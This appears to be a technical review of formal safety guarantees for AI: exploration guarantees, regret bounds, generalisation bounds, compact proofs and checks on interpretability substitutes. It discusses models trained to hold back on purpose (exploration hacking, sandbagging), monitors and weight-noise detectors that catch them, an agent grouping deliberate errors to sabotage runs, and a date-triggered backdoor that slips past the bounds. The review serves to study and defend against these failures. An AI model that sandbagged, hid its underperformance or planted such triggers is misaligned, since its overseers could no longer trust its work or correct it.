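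The exploration guarantee is also the weaker premise. A model with a hidden objective would still satisfy it if it played every debate to win, and its error rate at equilibrium would be at most ε′, like any other model's. Its remaining errors might be malicious instead of random, and Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error is the worst one available. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the reward, because if the judge rewards wrong answers, a model that explores thoroughly will get better at giving them.

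### What evidence could supply it

Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will require new techniques that look inside the model. Three of their suggestions do so:

- **Heuristic explanations** are estimates of a network's behaviour computed from its weights. Researchers might use them to predict whether training has levelled off because of an equilibrium or because of a failure to explore.
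- **Perturbation analysis** draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a network's loss changes around its trained weights. Researchers would use structure in the weights to find out whether some extra training data would have an outsized effect on reward. If so, the model may have been avoiding something.
- **Eliciting bad contexts** means searching for inputs on which the model would behave differently, such as a prompt that brings out the missing counterargument.

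Buhl and colleagues also suggest methods that use only behaviour. Developers could train a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration. They could use the best of many answers from a weaker, trusted model as a lower bound on what the stronger model should discover. Or they could freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward barely falls, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking, although an estimator that held back its own best moves would produce the same result.

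None of these yet works well enough. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust exploration guarantees and call this a major gap. Theorems already show that gradient descent converges efficiently for convex losses. For real networks, Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes singular learning theory will provide a principled way to choose small changes to the weights. If performance survives those changes, developers can be more confident that the model is not exploration hacking. He describes the field as "pretty far from such results".

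Even a successful test of this kind could miss a strategy that the model has learned to avoid thoroughly, because the test makes only small changes to the weights and the strategy might appear only after a large one. A theorem would have to show how far from the current model the test can detect strategies, and what its result implies about how much reward the model is failing to collect.

### Detecting models that hold back

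Researchers have begun to test detection methods on models deliberately trained to hold back. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model to write faulty code in response to a line that loads a software package often used for safety evaluations. The code ran without errors but contained logical mistakes. Further reinforcement learning failed to restore the model's full ability, but two detection methods worked.

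For one, a second language model read the code and a short justification, then rated how suspicious it looked. To make the comparison fair, Jang and colleagues also gave this monitor work from smaller models of the same family (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) that really were less able. The monitor reliably told the two groups apart, and did only slightly worse without specific hints in its instructions about what to look for.

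For the other method, Jang and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's weights and measured how well it then wrote code. Performance fell steadily when the cue was absent. When the cue was present, performance first rose and then collapsed, presumably because moderate noise damaged the model's tendency to hold back before it damaged the underlying skill. Both methods also worked on a model trained to do badly on biology questions by searching for unhelpful terms.

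Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected. Their models openly reason about underperforming before they answer, and the narrow training that created the habit also made it easy to disrupt. The noise went only into the adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts, which is where the habit was trained in. A model that learned to hold back during its main training would have no such separate set of weights to target. A debater could also hold back more selectively, winning most of its debates but avoiding one kind of argument, which would leave a monitor much less to notice.

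Probes have had mixed results on the related problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors examined models without knowing which were sandbagging. Their deception probes correctly identified one sandbagging model, but also gave false positives on unrelated behaviours, and the auditors found the results hard to calibrate, validate and trust. In an analysis after the exercise, probes beat behavioural methods across many evaluation tasks.

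Both sets of experiments test whether a detector notices a model that is holding back, but an exploration guarantee has to establish that a model the detector does not flag has little reward left to find. To support that with experiments, researchers would need to measure how often the detector misses models that are good at hiding that they are holding back. Jang and colleagues leave building such models to future work.

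### What the bound leaves open

Suppose that a developer did obtain an exploration guarantee, and that the regret bound of 1,100 for 10,000 decisions is correct. If the agent's total regret is only 300 after 9,200 decisions, the bound still allows another 800 units, enough for the agent to fail completely on every one of the remaining 800 decisions. Retraining every ten decisions would probably stop such a run of failures early, but the bound does not guarantee this. The developer also cannot use up the slack beforehand by training on every mistake the model might make, because that would require finding them all first.

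The slack weakens the claim that the agent cannot do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging a research project takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that a developer can use the error rate and the number of actions to calculate how many bad actions to expect in a single run. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are spread over 20 runs and Z is 50. An error rate of 1% gives 100 errors in all, an average of five per run, which is well below Z. But if the 1% is an average over the whole deployment, all 100 errors could fall in two runs and sabotage both. An agent that made mistakes deliberately would group them this way. To rule this out, the developer needs an error rate that holds within each run.

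Retraining also changes the agent's weights. With an update every ten decisions, the agent goes through about 1,000 successive sets of weights. The developer would have to repeat any inspection after each update, or show that an update cannot undo what an earlier inspection established.

The argument fails in a high-stakes setting. Suppose one decision could do as much harm as all 10,000 decisions together could before, so that ρ is 10,000. The bound then becomes 11 million, which is useless when the total possible loss is 10,000. Online training no longer helps, because it corrects errors only after they happen, and a single error could already do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They hope careful use of earlier systems, in settings like the sealed datacentre, could produce much of the research needed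 to make later ones safe.

They also suggest debating candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, so that it would learn while errors are still harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* applies a similar idea with a mentor, giving an algorithm for environments where mistakes can be irreversible. Both its regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The algorithm requires a mentor who knows what to do, and people might not be able to mentor an agent that is better than they are at research. AISI's list of open problems includes finding a regret bound that allows for irreversible traps and still holds when the true environment lies outside the learner's hypothesis class.

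### Whether deep networks have regret bounds at all

The proof of the square-root term assumes a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano acknowledges that this prevents an easy proof, but he expects a similar bound to hold in practice. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best weights, this limits an unaligned model as much as an aligned one, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone who proposes an alignment method already has to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation would supply most of what the regret bound needs. He also considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with such bounds, and says he would change his mind if new experiments were not.

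Theorists have proved regret bounds for some methods that developers use on language models. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies methods that repeatedly update a model on fresh human preferences. Earlier bounds on their regret grew with the logarithm of T. Kang attributes this growth to how those proofs measure regret, which also counts the effect of randomness in the model's answers during training. He proves that regret stays constant when only the model's top-ranked answer is counted. This result gives Christiano's expectation some support, to the extent that the theorem's assumptions hold.

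Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who develops a learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, is more doubtful about what current theory can offer. She told Will Petillo in an interview that nobody understands deep learning mathematically. Theorists know which functions older methods, such as support vector machines, can learn and under what conditions. For deep networks they have only partial results, such as ones for networks with two or three layers and proofs that in some situations one network cannot feasibly learn to imitate another. Networks still succeed on many real problems, and Kosoy suggests that they may be learning from some underlying hypothesis class that happens to fit the world well but that nobody has described mathematically.

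A Bayesian regret bound also needs a prior, which assigns an initial probability to each hypothesis in the class. According to Kosoy, the right prior for deep learning is also unknown. AISI's agenda cites her work when it calls for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows both planning and regret to be computed in a reasonable time. Christiano can do without a prior because he is asking whether low-stakes alignment is a promising problem to work on, and a plausible heuristic argument is enough to answer that. A certificate needs more than a heuristic argument, because an inspector cannot show that a network belongs to a class that nobody has defined.

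## Generalisation bounds that reward a simple explanation

Nobody has described the class of functions that deep networks learn from, but theorists can define narrower classes and check whether a trained network falls into one. One attractive candidate is networks whose behaviour has a simple explanation. Such a network has presumably fitted few accidental patterns in its training data, so a bound on the gap between its training and test error could be tighter. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem of this kind in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*.

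### Local linear explanations

A local explanation is a simple function, usually linear, that approximates a complicated model near one input. LIME, a popular method, makes small random changes to the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear function to them. If a network predicts house prices, the explanation might add 2,000 dollars per square metre near one house and 5,000 near another.

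Li and colleagues measure the quality of these explanations with "mirrored neighborhood fidelity" (MNF). Despite the name it is an error, so lower is better. To compute it, draw an input x from the data, draw a second point x′ near x, and use the explanation built at x′ to predict the network's output at x. MNF is the average squared difference between this prediction and the real output:

MNF = average of (f(x) − g_x′(x))².

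The bound also depends on how much the neighbourhoods of the m training points overlap. The disjointedness factor ρ measures this, and is 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m if none of them overlap. In a simple case where every neighbourhood holds the same share p of the data, ρ is 1/√p, so it is 10 when each holds 1%.

With high probability over the draw of the training sample, the theorem holds for every network f and every system of explanations g at once:

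test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on training data + a term of order B·ρ·R·ln m.

The errors are mean squared errors, and B limits the size of the outputs. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions, which measures how well the best of them can match random labels. For linear functions it usually shrinks as 1/√m. With 10,000 examples and neighbourhoods that each hold 1% of the data, ρR is about 10/100 = 0.1, ignoring constants. The complexity term would be the same for one linear function fitted to the 100 examples in a single neighbourhood. The number of weights in the network does not appear in the bound.

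The multipliers come from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which limits the network's error on new data to twice the explanations' error plus twice the MNF. Because the explanations are simple, their error on new data is close to their error on the training data, which a second use of the inequality bounds in terms of the network's training error. The theorem therefore multiplies the network's training error by 4, so it limits the gap between training and test error only for networks that fit their training data closely.

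Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, which lowers ρ, but each linear function must then approximate the network over a larger region, which raises MNF. The bound is informative only if some width keeps both small. Li and colleagues looked for such widths using neural networks trained on several small regression data sets. At some intermediate widths, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 without a sharp rise in MNF. The complexity term then shrinks roughly as m^−0.3, so halving it requires ten times as much data.

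Another experiment fitted explanations on half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half. Wider neighbourhoods mostly brought the two MNF values closer, as a companion theorem predicts. Neither experiment compared the main bound with a network's test error, so it remains unclear whether the bound's terms ever sum to a useful value.

For images and other inputs with many features, practical neighbourhoods almost certainly hardly overlap, so ρ is close to √m. In their plain-language account of the work, *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) call the bound vacuous in this case because more data no longer reduces the complexity term. Computing the bound also requires new inputs, though not their labels, and anyone who can label those inputs can test the network directly instead.

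### Paying for a description in bits

A more general measure of simplicity is the number of bits it takes to write a model down. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that assigns a binary string to each model, with no string forming the beginning of another. If b is the length of a model's string, the quantities 2^(−b) then add up to at most 1 over all models. The proof gives each model a share 2^(−b) of the tolerated failure probability δ and applies Hoeffding's inequality to it separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the code,

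true error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The finite-class bound is the special case in which all strings have the same length. For n = 1,000,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a description of 10,000 bits gives a margin of about 0.059, and one of 1,000,000 bits gives about 0.59. Beyond about 2.9 million bits the bound is vacuous. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write out weight by weight, so its description must be compressed more than fivefold for the bound not to be vacuous.

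Interpretability could supply the short description. If researchers showed that the network computes exactly the same function as a short program, they could use the program's length instead. At eight bits per character, 10,000 bits is 1,250 characters, or perhaps thirty lines of code.

### Choosing the class too late

These bounds are proved only for classes of functions fixed before anyone sees the sample, so they are easy to misuse. In Seldin's example of predicting even birthdays from identity numbers, a lookup table built from 10,000 student records makes no training errors but is wrong about half the time on new students. Suppose an inspector examines the table and then defines a class with two members, the table and the rule "always even". The finite-class margin for two functions is 0.016, so the inspector concludes that the table errs on at most 1.6% of new students. The arithmetic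 is correct, but the bound doesn't apply because the inspector built the class from the same sample that the bound uses.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction to hypotheses that someone judges interpretable. The judgement may depend on the task, the audience or held-out data, but they explicitly require that it not depend on the training sample. They leave the case where it does as an open problem.

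Even when the class is properly fixed, a useful bound requires knowing its size. Restricting a learner to a subset of a class never increases the worst gap between training and true error, but this helps little when the bound for the full class is vacuous. A panel of people might agree that a network is understandable without anyone knowing how many other networks they would also call understandable.

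An inspector may search for a short description after training if the language was fixed beforehand. The bound covers every string in the code, so it holds however the inspector finds the description. Choosing among 1,024 languages listed in advance adds 10 bits, which barely changes a margin of 0.059. But the inspector cannot invent a language after training in which the trained network is a built-in command, because that would shorten the description to one bit and repeat the mistake with the lookup table.

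Training part of the model on separate data is also legitimate, though simplicity can then contribute little to the guarantee. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained an image classifier on half of the CIFAR10 training set, a standard collection of small photographs. They then trained a small adjustment to it on other images and counted only the bits that describe the adjustment, about 0.03 kilobytes. The adjustment improved the classifier only marginally, if at all. Nearly all the learning had happened on images that are not used in the bound, and the other images served more or less as a test set.

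### When the description is only approximate

A reading of a network rarely reproduces it exactly. The approximation inequality allows for this:

error(model) ≤ error(description) + disagreement rate.

Whenever the network is wrong, either the description gives the same wrong answer or the two disagree. If a description errs on 3% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 2%, the network errs on at most 5%. Li and colleagues' theorem applies the same idea to squared errors, with MNF as the measure of disagreement.

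Compression bounds also need this extra term. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* that such a bound applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. Bazinet and colleagues supply the term by comparing the two models on unlabelled inputs.

Their main CIFAR10 network had a test error of 5.84%. The bound on the compressed classifier's error was 20.15%, and allowing for its disagreement with the main network raised the bound to 35.06% for the main network. Their best bound, 17.36%, came from a stand-in trained on a random subset of the data and evaluated on the rest. The stand-in's guarantee was therefore an ordinary test-set bound, which did not depend on how simple the stand-in was.

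With labels for the about 9,000 images used to measure disagreement, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 7.4% for the main network directly. Using a stand-in needs fewer labels but gives a much weaker guarantee. Like a test set, this guarantee can also miss rare faults, and it does not cover inputs from another distribution.

The inequality could be more useful where graders are unreliable, because people can check whether two systems agree without knowing the right answers. Someone would still have to establish that the description is right, perhaps by checking a short program by hand. When reliable graders are available, estimating the disagreement from samples gains little over using a test set. Bounding the disagreement by proof, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers, would be the real improvement.

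### The newest bounds for language models

The first non-vacuous bounds for large language models date from 2024. Those bounds relied on extreme compression, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). That paper used 4 bits per weight, and its bounds were the best available until *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presented a much shorter code.

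Storing the weights costs the same however little information they hold, so Qiu and colleagues describe the training process instead:

1. A student model generates many candidate batches of training text, using random numbers that anyone with the seed can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, usually trained on real data, serves to select one batch, in such a way that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution.
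3. The code stores only the position of that batch in the list, and the student trains on it.
4. The process repeats until training ends.

Anyone who has the student's starting weights, the training settings, the seed and the list of positions can rerun the training and get exactly the same student. Each position takes few bits to encode when the student already produces text much like the teacher's.

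For models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common recipe for using computing power efficiently, the code takes about one bit per weight. The bound has a different form because the tokens in a text are not independent. If C is the description length per training token (b ln 2/D for D tokens, plus a small term for the failure probability), the margin is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

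where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and leaving out Σ, one bit per weight gives a margin of about 0.64 and 4 bits per weight about 2.0. Guessing uniformly would score a loss of 10.8 on this scale.

Qiu and colleagues' bounds also tighten as models grow, up to billions of weights. This is good evidence that large networks are much simpler than one would expect from their number of weights. But the code describes the student, so a guarantee for a model trained in the ordinary way would again need a disagreement term. The code also doesn't explain anything to a human reader. For a billion weights, it is a list of positions about 125 megabytes long, and nobody has to look inside the network to produce it.

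Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, come closer to using interpretability. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a language model, allow it to use only a fixed pool of its features, and count the possible pools. Their bounds, in bits per token, are better than guessing:

| Model | Measured loss with the autoencoder | Bound | Uniform guessing |
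|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Both the model and the autoencoder were fixed before the evaluation sample was drawn, so the bound doesn't have to count the bits needed to describe their weights. But Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the model directly, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this gives a tighter bound. For GPT-2 Small and their 70,000 evaluation sequences, the direct margin would be about 0.08 bits, whereas the penalty for choosing a pool is about 7 bits. They defend the looser bound because it links generalisation to sparse internal features. That defence would be stronger if the pool were small, but for GPT-2 Small it contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features.

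A prompt is a description that people can read. If a developer adapts a frozen model by choosing a 20-token prompt, a code that treats all 50,000 tokens alike needs about 312 bits for the prompt, which gives a margin of 0.74 with 200 labelled examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that such codes can make bounds vacuous on small samples, and proposes more informative ones. If a code fixed in advance needed only 60 bits for the same prompt, the margin would fall to 0.34. The bound covers the accuracy of the frozen model with that prompt, even though people have read only the prompt and not the model.

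### Simple rules can be harmful

The bound penalises a rule for its length, whatever the rule does. Suppose a 10,000-bit program writes correct software, and someone adds an instruction to insert a security flaw from a certain date onwards. If the addition takes 200 bits, the margin for a million examples rises from 0.0589 to 0.0595. No training example has a date that late, so the training error stays the same. The program is now dangerous, but the bound still holds because it covers only inputs from the training distribution.

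Li and colleagues give a small example of the same problem with local explanations. Their function is f = x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is always 0 in the data. The linear explanation x₁ therefore fits the data perfectly, and MNF is zero. But with β = 1,000, f is −999 when both features are 1, while the explanation predicts 1. They also add a third feature, x₃, which always equals x₁ in the data. The explanations x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ then fit equally well, although the function uses only x₁ on the data. An inspector who chose x₃ would mispredict the function when x₁ and x₃ differed.

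A long description doesn't indicate that a model is harmful either. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on text had longer codes than models trained on images, and random strings gave very short codes because they contain nothing to learn. The code length reflects how much a model has learned, so a harmless model that has learned a great deal will also have a long code.

To rule out harmful behaviour, an inspector needs a class of programs defined by what they do, such as those whose output never depends on the date. A short description of the network would help, since a person can read thirty lines of code and notice a date check. But an approximate description may omit the check. A rare fault adds almost nothing to the rate at which the description and the network disagree, so the description could match the network on every sampled input and still omit the fault.

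## Machine-checked accuracy proofs for a small transformer

A proof that covers all inputs must either rule out a rare fault or count it as an error. Gross and colleagues produced such proofs for transformers small enough to run on every possible input, so they could compare the proven accuracy with the actual accuracy. They call these proofs compact because checking one takes far less computation than running the model on every input.

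### The task and the network

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. Each network has about 8,300 weights and was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total.

The network computes its answer in four steps:

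1. It turns each number into a vector of 32 values and adds a vector that encodes the number's position.
2. A single attention head scores each of the four numbers against the last one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The head averages the vectors using these weights and converts the average into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer.
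4. A direct path adds a contribution that depends only on the last number. The answer with the highest total wins.

Gross and colleagues read the algorithm from the products of the weight matrices. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by 1.24 on average, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the sequence 17, 39, 40, 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and 23% to 39. The rest of the head copies the attended numbers to the output. Full attention to a number raises its output score about 22 points above the others on average, so here 40 gets about 17 points and 39 about 5. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but only around one sequence in 10,000 contains only numbers that small.

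The lead is much smaller for 39, 39, 40, 39. The three 39s together attract 47% of the attention, so 40 leads by only about 1.5 points. Entries in the direct path are typically 2.5 points in size, which is enough to reverse the result. Short proofs lose most of their accuracy on sequences like this, where the runner-up is close.

### Proofs that use more of the reading

Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences of four numbers proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. This takes about a minute, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by about 64.

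The first shortcut is a proof whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It works because attention produces a weighted average. In one group of sequences, the largest number is 40, the last is 5, and two of the first three places hold numbers below 40. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right when both places hold 17 and when both hold 39, then it is right when one holds 17 and the other 39. The program can therefore test the 40 possible numbers one at a time, putting each in both places and assuming the least favourable order. If 38 pass, it certifies 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the group's 4,800 sequences. A cruder version that allowed all the attention to fall on a wrong number would prove only that accuracy is at least 0%.

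There are 87,360 combinations of a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number, each with a few possible counts. A proof that takes less work can't test every smaller number separately. Since attention depends mainly on size, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the whole group. It then counts any sequence whose next-largest number is too close to the largest as an error. If every smaller number had to be at least 6 below the largest, for instance, only (59/64)⁴, or 72%, of sequences would remain.

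Assuming the worst about several parts separately also lowers the accuracy that can be proved. Suppose one term in the output is 10 when the largest number is even and −10 when it is odd, and a second term is about −10 and 10 in the same two cases. Their sum is always near 0, but their separate minimums add up to about −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before taking minimums. This raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

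They tried 102 proof strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the cheaper kind. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | What it takes from the reading | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | separate paths; order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | small numbers form one group | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
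| Low-rank attention | attention mostly follows one direction | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | the direct path is also nearly simple | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Quadratic attention | no multiplying out of the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | the same for the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The trade-off worsens further down the table. The last few proofs should scale better to large vocabularies, but with a vocabulary of only 64 numbers they save almost no computation and prove much lower accuracy. All of them still multiply out the copying matrix, which Gross and colleagues could not bound with fewer operations.

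The method is most useful for longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and establishes an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. For 5 and 10 numbers, the bounds are 94.1% and 91.4%.

A test set would still give a better figure for average accuracy. The 20-number models are right about 99.5% of the time, so testing one on 10,000 fresh random sequences would typically give a lower bound of about 98% with 99% confidence. But it cannot identify untested sequences on which the model is certain to be right.

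### Why a wrong reading cannot make the bound false

Each compact proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a theorem that this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy for any setting of the weights. A researcher's interpretation of the network affects only how they design the program. If they wrongly believed that the networks attended to the smallest number in the input and built a program around that idea, a valid theorem would still guarantee that the program's output was a lower bound on accuracy, but the bound would be close to zero.

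The method is therefore sound, even for networks built to deceive an inspector. It is not complete, so a highly accurate network can receive a poor bound if its computation does not match the interpretation.

Gross and colleagues measured how nearly a single direction accounts for the attention scores in each of the 151 models by comparing the two largest components of the matrix that produces them. The ratio of the largest to the second largest averaged about 620. For one family of proofs, a line fitted to the results predicts that the program will certify 54% of a model's true accuracy at a ratio of 500 and 59% at a ratio of 750. The ratio explains about 41% of the variation in the share certified, so it is a useful but incomplete measure of how well the interpretation fits a model.

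However, interpretations that fit the network better give tighter bounds only among proofs of the same kind. Across the whole set of proofs, using more of the interpretation shortens a proof but doesn't generally tighten the bound, because each simplification discards some of what the network does.

"Machine-checked" slightly overstates how these proofs were verified. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that a computer calculates the bound but that the general theorem was proved with pen and paper. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step, could verify the theorem as well. For the subcubic proofs, the paper gives only a sketch of the argument that the program's output is a valid bound. The theorem is also about exact real numbers, while the program and the network use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues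 leave bounding the difference to future work and expect existing methods to handle it, but a certificate for a network that someone might have tampered with should account for the difference.

### The premises that remain

A compact proof uses no sample, so it does not need to assume independent sampling. It also does not need to assume that the network belongs to a benign class, because the theorem holds for every network with this architecture. Once the program has measured everything that the interpretation of the network leaves out, the proof does not need to assume that the interpretation is correct either.

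Someone still has to choose the distribution of inputs, and Gross and colleagues use the uniform distribution over all valid sequences. Their program divides the sequences into groups and bounds the accuracy in each, so changing the distribution only requires reweighting the groups. But the bound may become much worse, and it would guarantee nothing for a user who supplied only uncertified sequences. A bound of 95.3% under the uniform distribution leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, even though the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

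The proof establishes that the network answers every certified sequence correctly, however often each one occurs, so the guarantee for those sequences holds under distribution shift. This is a stronger result than any average over a test set. It is possible because the network accepts only the 64 numbers in its vocabulary, so the full list of inputs is known in advance.

The proof also takes its specification as a premise. Here the specification is a formula in which the correct answer is the largest number and every mistake counts equally. The general method allows any score that can be computed from the inputs, their labels and the network's outputs. A proof can't establish that the score measures what people care about, and nobody has written down a score for the absence of a hidden objective.

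### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle to longer and more interesting proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 to an output score, with signs that are effectively random. The errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right. But a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for all of them having the same sign and adding up to 10, so it cannot certify the answer.

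The same thing happens when the attention scores of the maximum-finding network are approximated. These scores come from a product of four matrices. In the network they examined most closely, Gross and colleagues removed the main directions from each matrix and found that what was left changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of two neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the real error is at most about a quarter of that gap.

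Finding that value requires multiplying the leftover matrices together, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Bounding each matrix separately and multiplying the four bounds gives about 43, or six steps. The proof then cannot rule out that the network attends as much to 34 as to 40, so the accuracy bound becomes trivial. A more careful row-by-row calculation, which also avoids the matrix multiplication, gives the 0.316 in the table.

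The looseness compounds as networks get deeper. If the worst-case calculation overstated the error by a factor of 5 at each of ten layers, it would overstate the final error by a factor of almost ten million.

In his interview with Filan, Gross says randomness is the biggest problem for proofs of this kind and distinguishes two kinds of noise. Some noise does nothing useful, and further training might suppress it. Other noise comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere, so removing it would damage the network. A proof would need to show that these circuits barely interfere with one another. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for 10,000 directions means comparing about 50 million pairs. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that the directions follow a pattern that a short proof can use. He says he has not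 yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling.

Gross and colleagues are more cautious. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation of why the noise fails to build up would be understandable to people. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. They mention the alternative of estimating what the noise typically does and no longer claiming a proof.

### From attention to neurons

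The maximum-finding networks contain only attention. Language models also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a nonlinear function to each position's vector. Gross told Filan that nonlinearities seem to be the hardest part to compress into a short proof. Gross and colleagues announced a follow-up on a one-layer transformer with an MLP, trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. This would be a useful test of the method, although the task is still defined by a formula and has a finite list of inputs.

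Gross was also working on a version that could run almost automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once. The crosscoder's features imply a certain loss for the model. To turn this into a proof, a researcher has to bound how far the features are from the real activations, and then how much that difference could change the output. The bound also has to cover any interaction between features, since otherwise someone would have to check every data point separately. Finding the features requires running the model on the whole data set, but a compact proof only has to be short to check.

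### Circuits with a proved match

Another line of work uses existing verification software to prove that a circuit matches the network it came from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image models of the kind researchers commonly use to test verifiers. They keep a chosen set of components, fix all the others at constant values, and check whether the reduced network still gives nearly the same output.

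Earlier methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead place the circuit next to a full copy of the network, feed both the same input, and give the pair to a verifier called α-β-CROWN. If the verifier succeeds, the two outputs differ by at most a stated tolerance for every input within a small distance of the chosen images. A second type of guarantee is for a fixed image and covers any values the removed components could reach over a region of inputs. This addresses the objection that setting a component to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally.

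They build the circuit by removing one component at a time and keeping each removal that passes the verifier. For a network with 1,000 components, one pass takes about 1,000 verifier calls. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million calls. Even then, the circuit can contain useless parts. In a toy example from the paper, two components carry the same signal and cancel each other, so removing only one breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm.

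In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues certified their circuits over whole regions of inputs, whereas circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input. Such a proof bounds the disagreement between the circuit and the network, but only around the chosen images. Extending it to a full distribution would require enough regions to cover nearly all the inputs that matter.

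### A formal test of language-model features

The work closest to language models is Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It examines two kinds of network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, that researchers train as readable substitutes for parts of a language model. A transcoder imitates an MLP by using a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. An auditor who reads these features is reading the substitute, so the findings apply to the model only as far as the substitute matches it.

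Ladner and Althoff look for a number δ such that, for every activation in a given region, each coordinate of the substitute's output is within δ of the model's. They build the region from the activations produced by rewordings of a sentence. An attack that finds a large difference gives a lower limit on the smallest valid δ, and a verifier gives an upper limit. The verifier computes a geometric shape guaranteed to contain all possible outputs, which takes about 1.4 minutes per sample and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier.

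Most of their results are for GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights in 12 layers. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier typically proves that δ is below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw changes of comparable size in the model's own activations when they reworded the input. The gap grows in later layers, until they doubt that the features still support a meaningful interpretation. The attacks also find larger differences in those layers, so loose bounds from the verifier cannot fully explain the growth.

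At layer 6, training an autoencoder to be easier to verify cut the proved difference by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, there were only two or three that the verifier could prove stay in the top 20 across the whole region. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes its next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful substitute for the model should have similarly fragile features.

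Ladner and Althoff note that a substitute can match the model closely and still have no feature for some unsafe concept. A safety auditor would then see nothing wrong, even with a small δ and a valid proof of faithfulness.

### How far this is from a language model's behaviour

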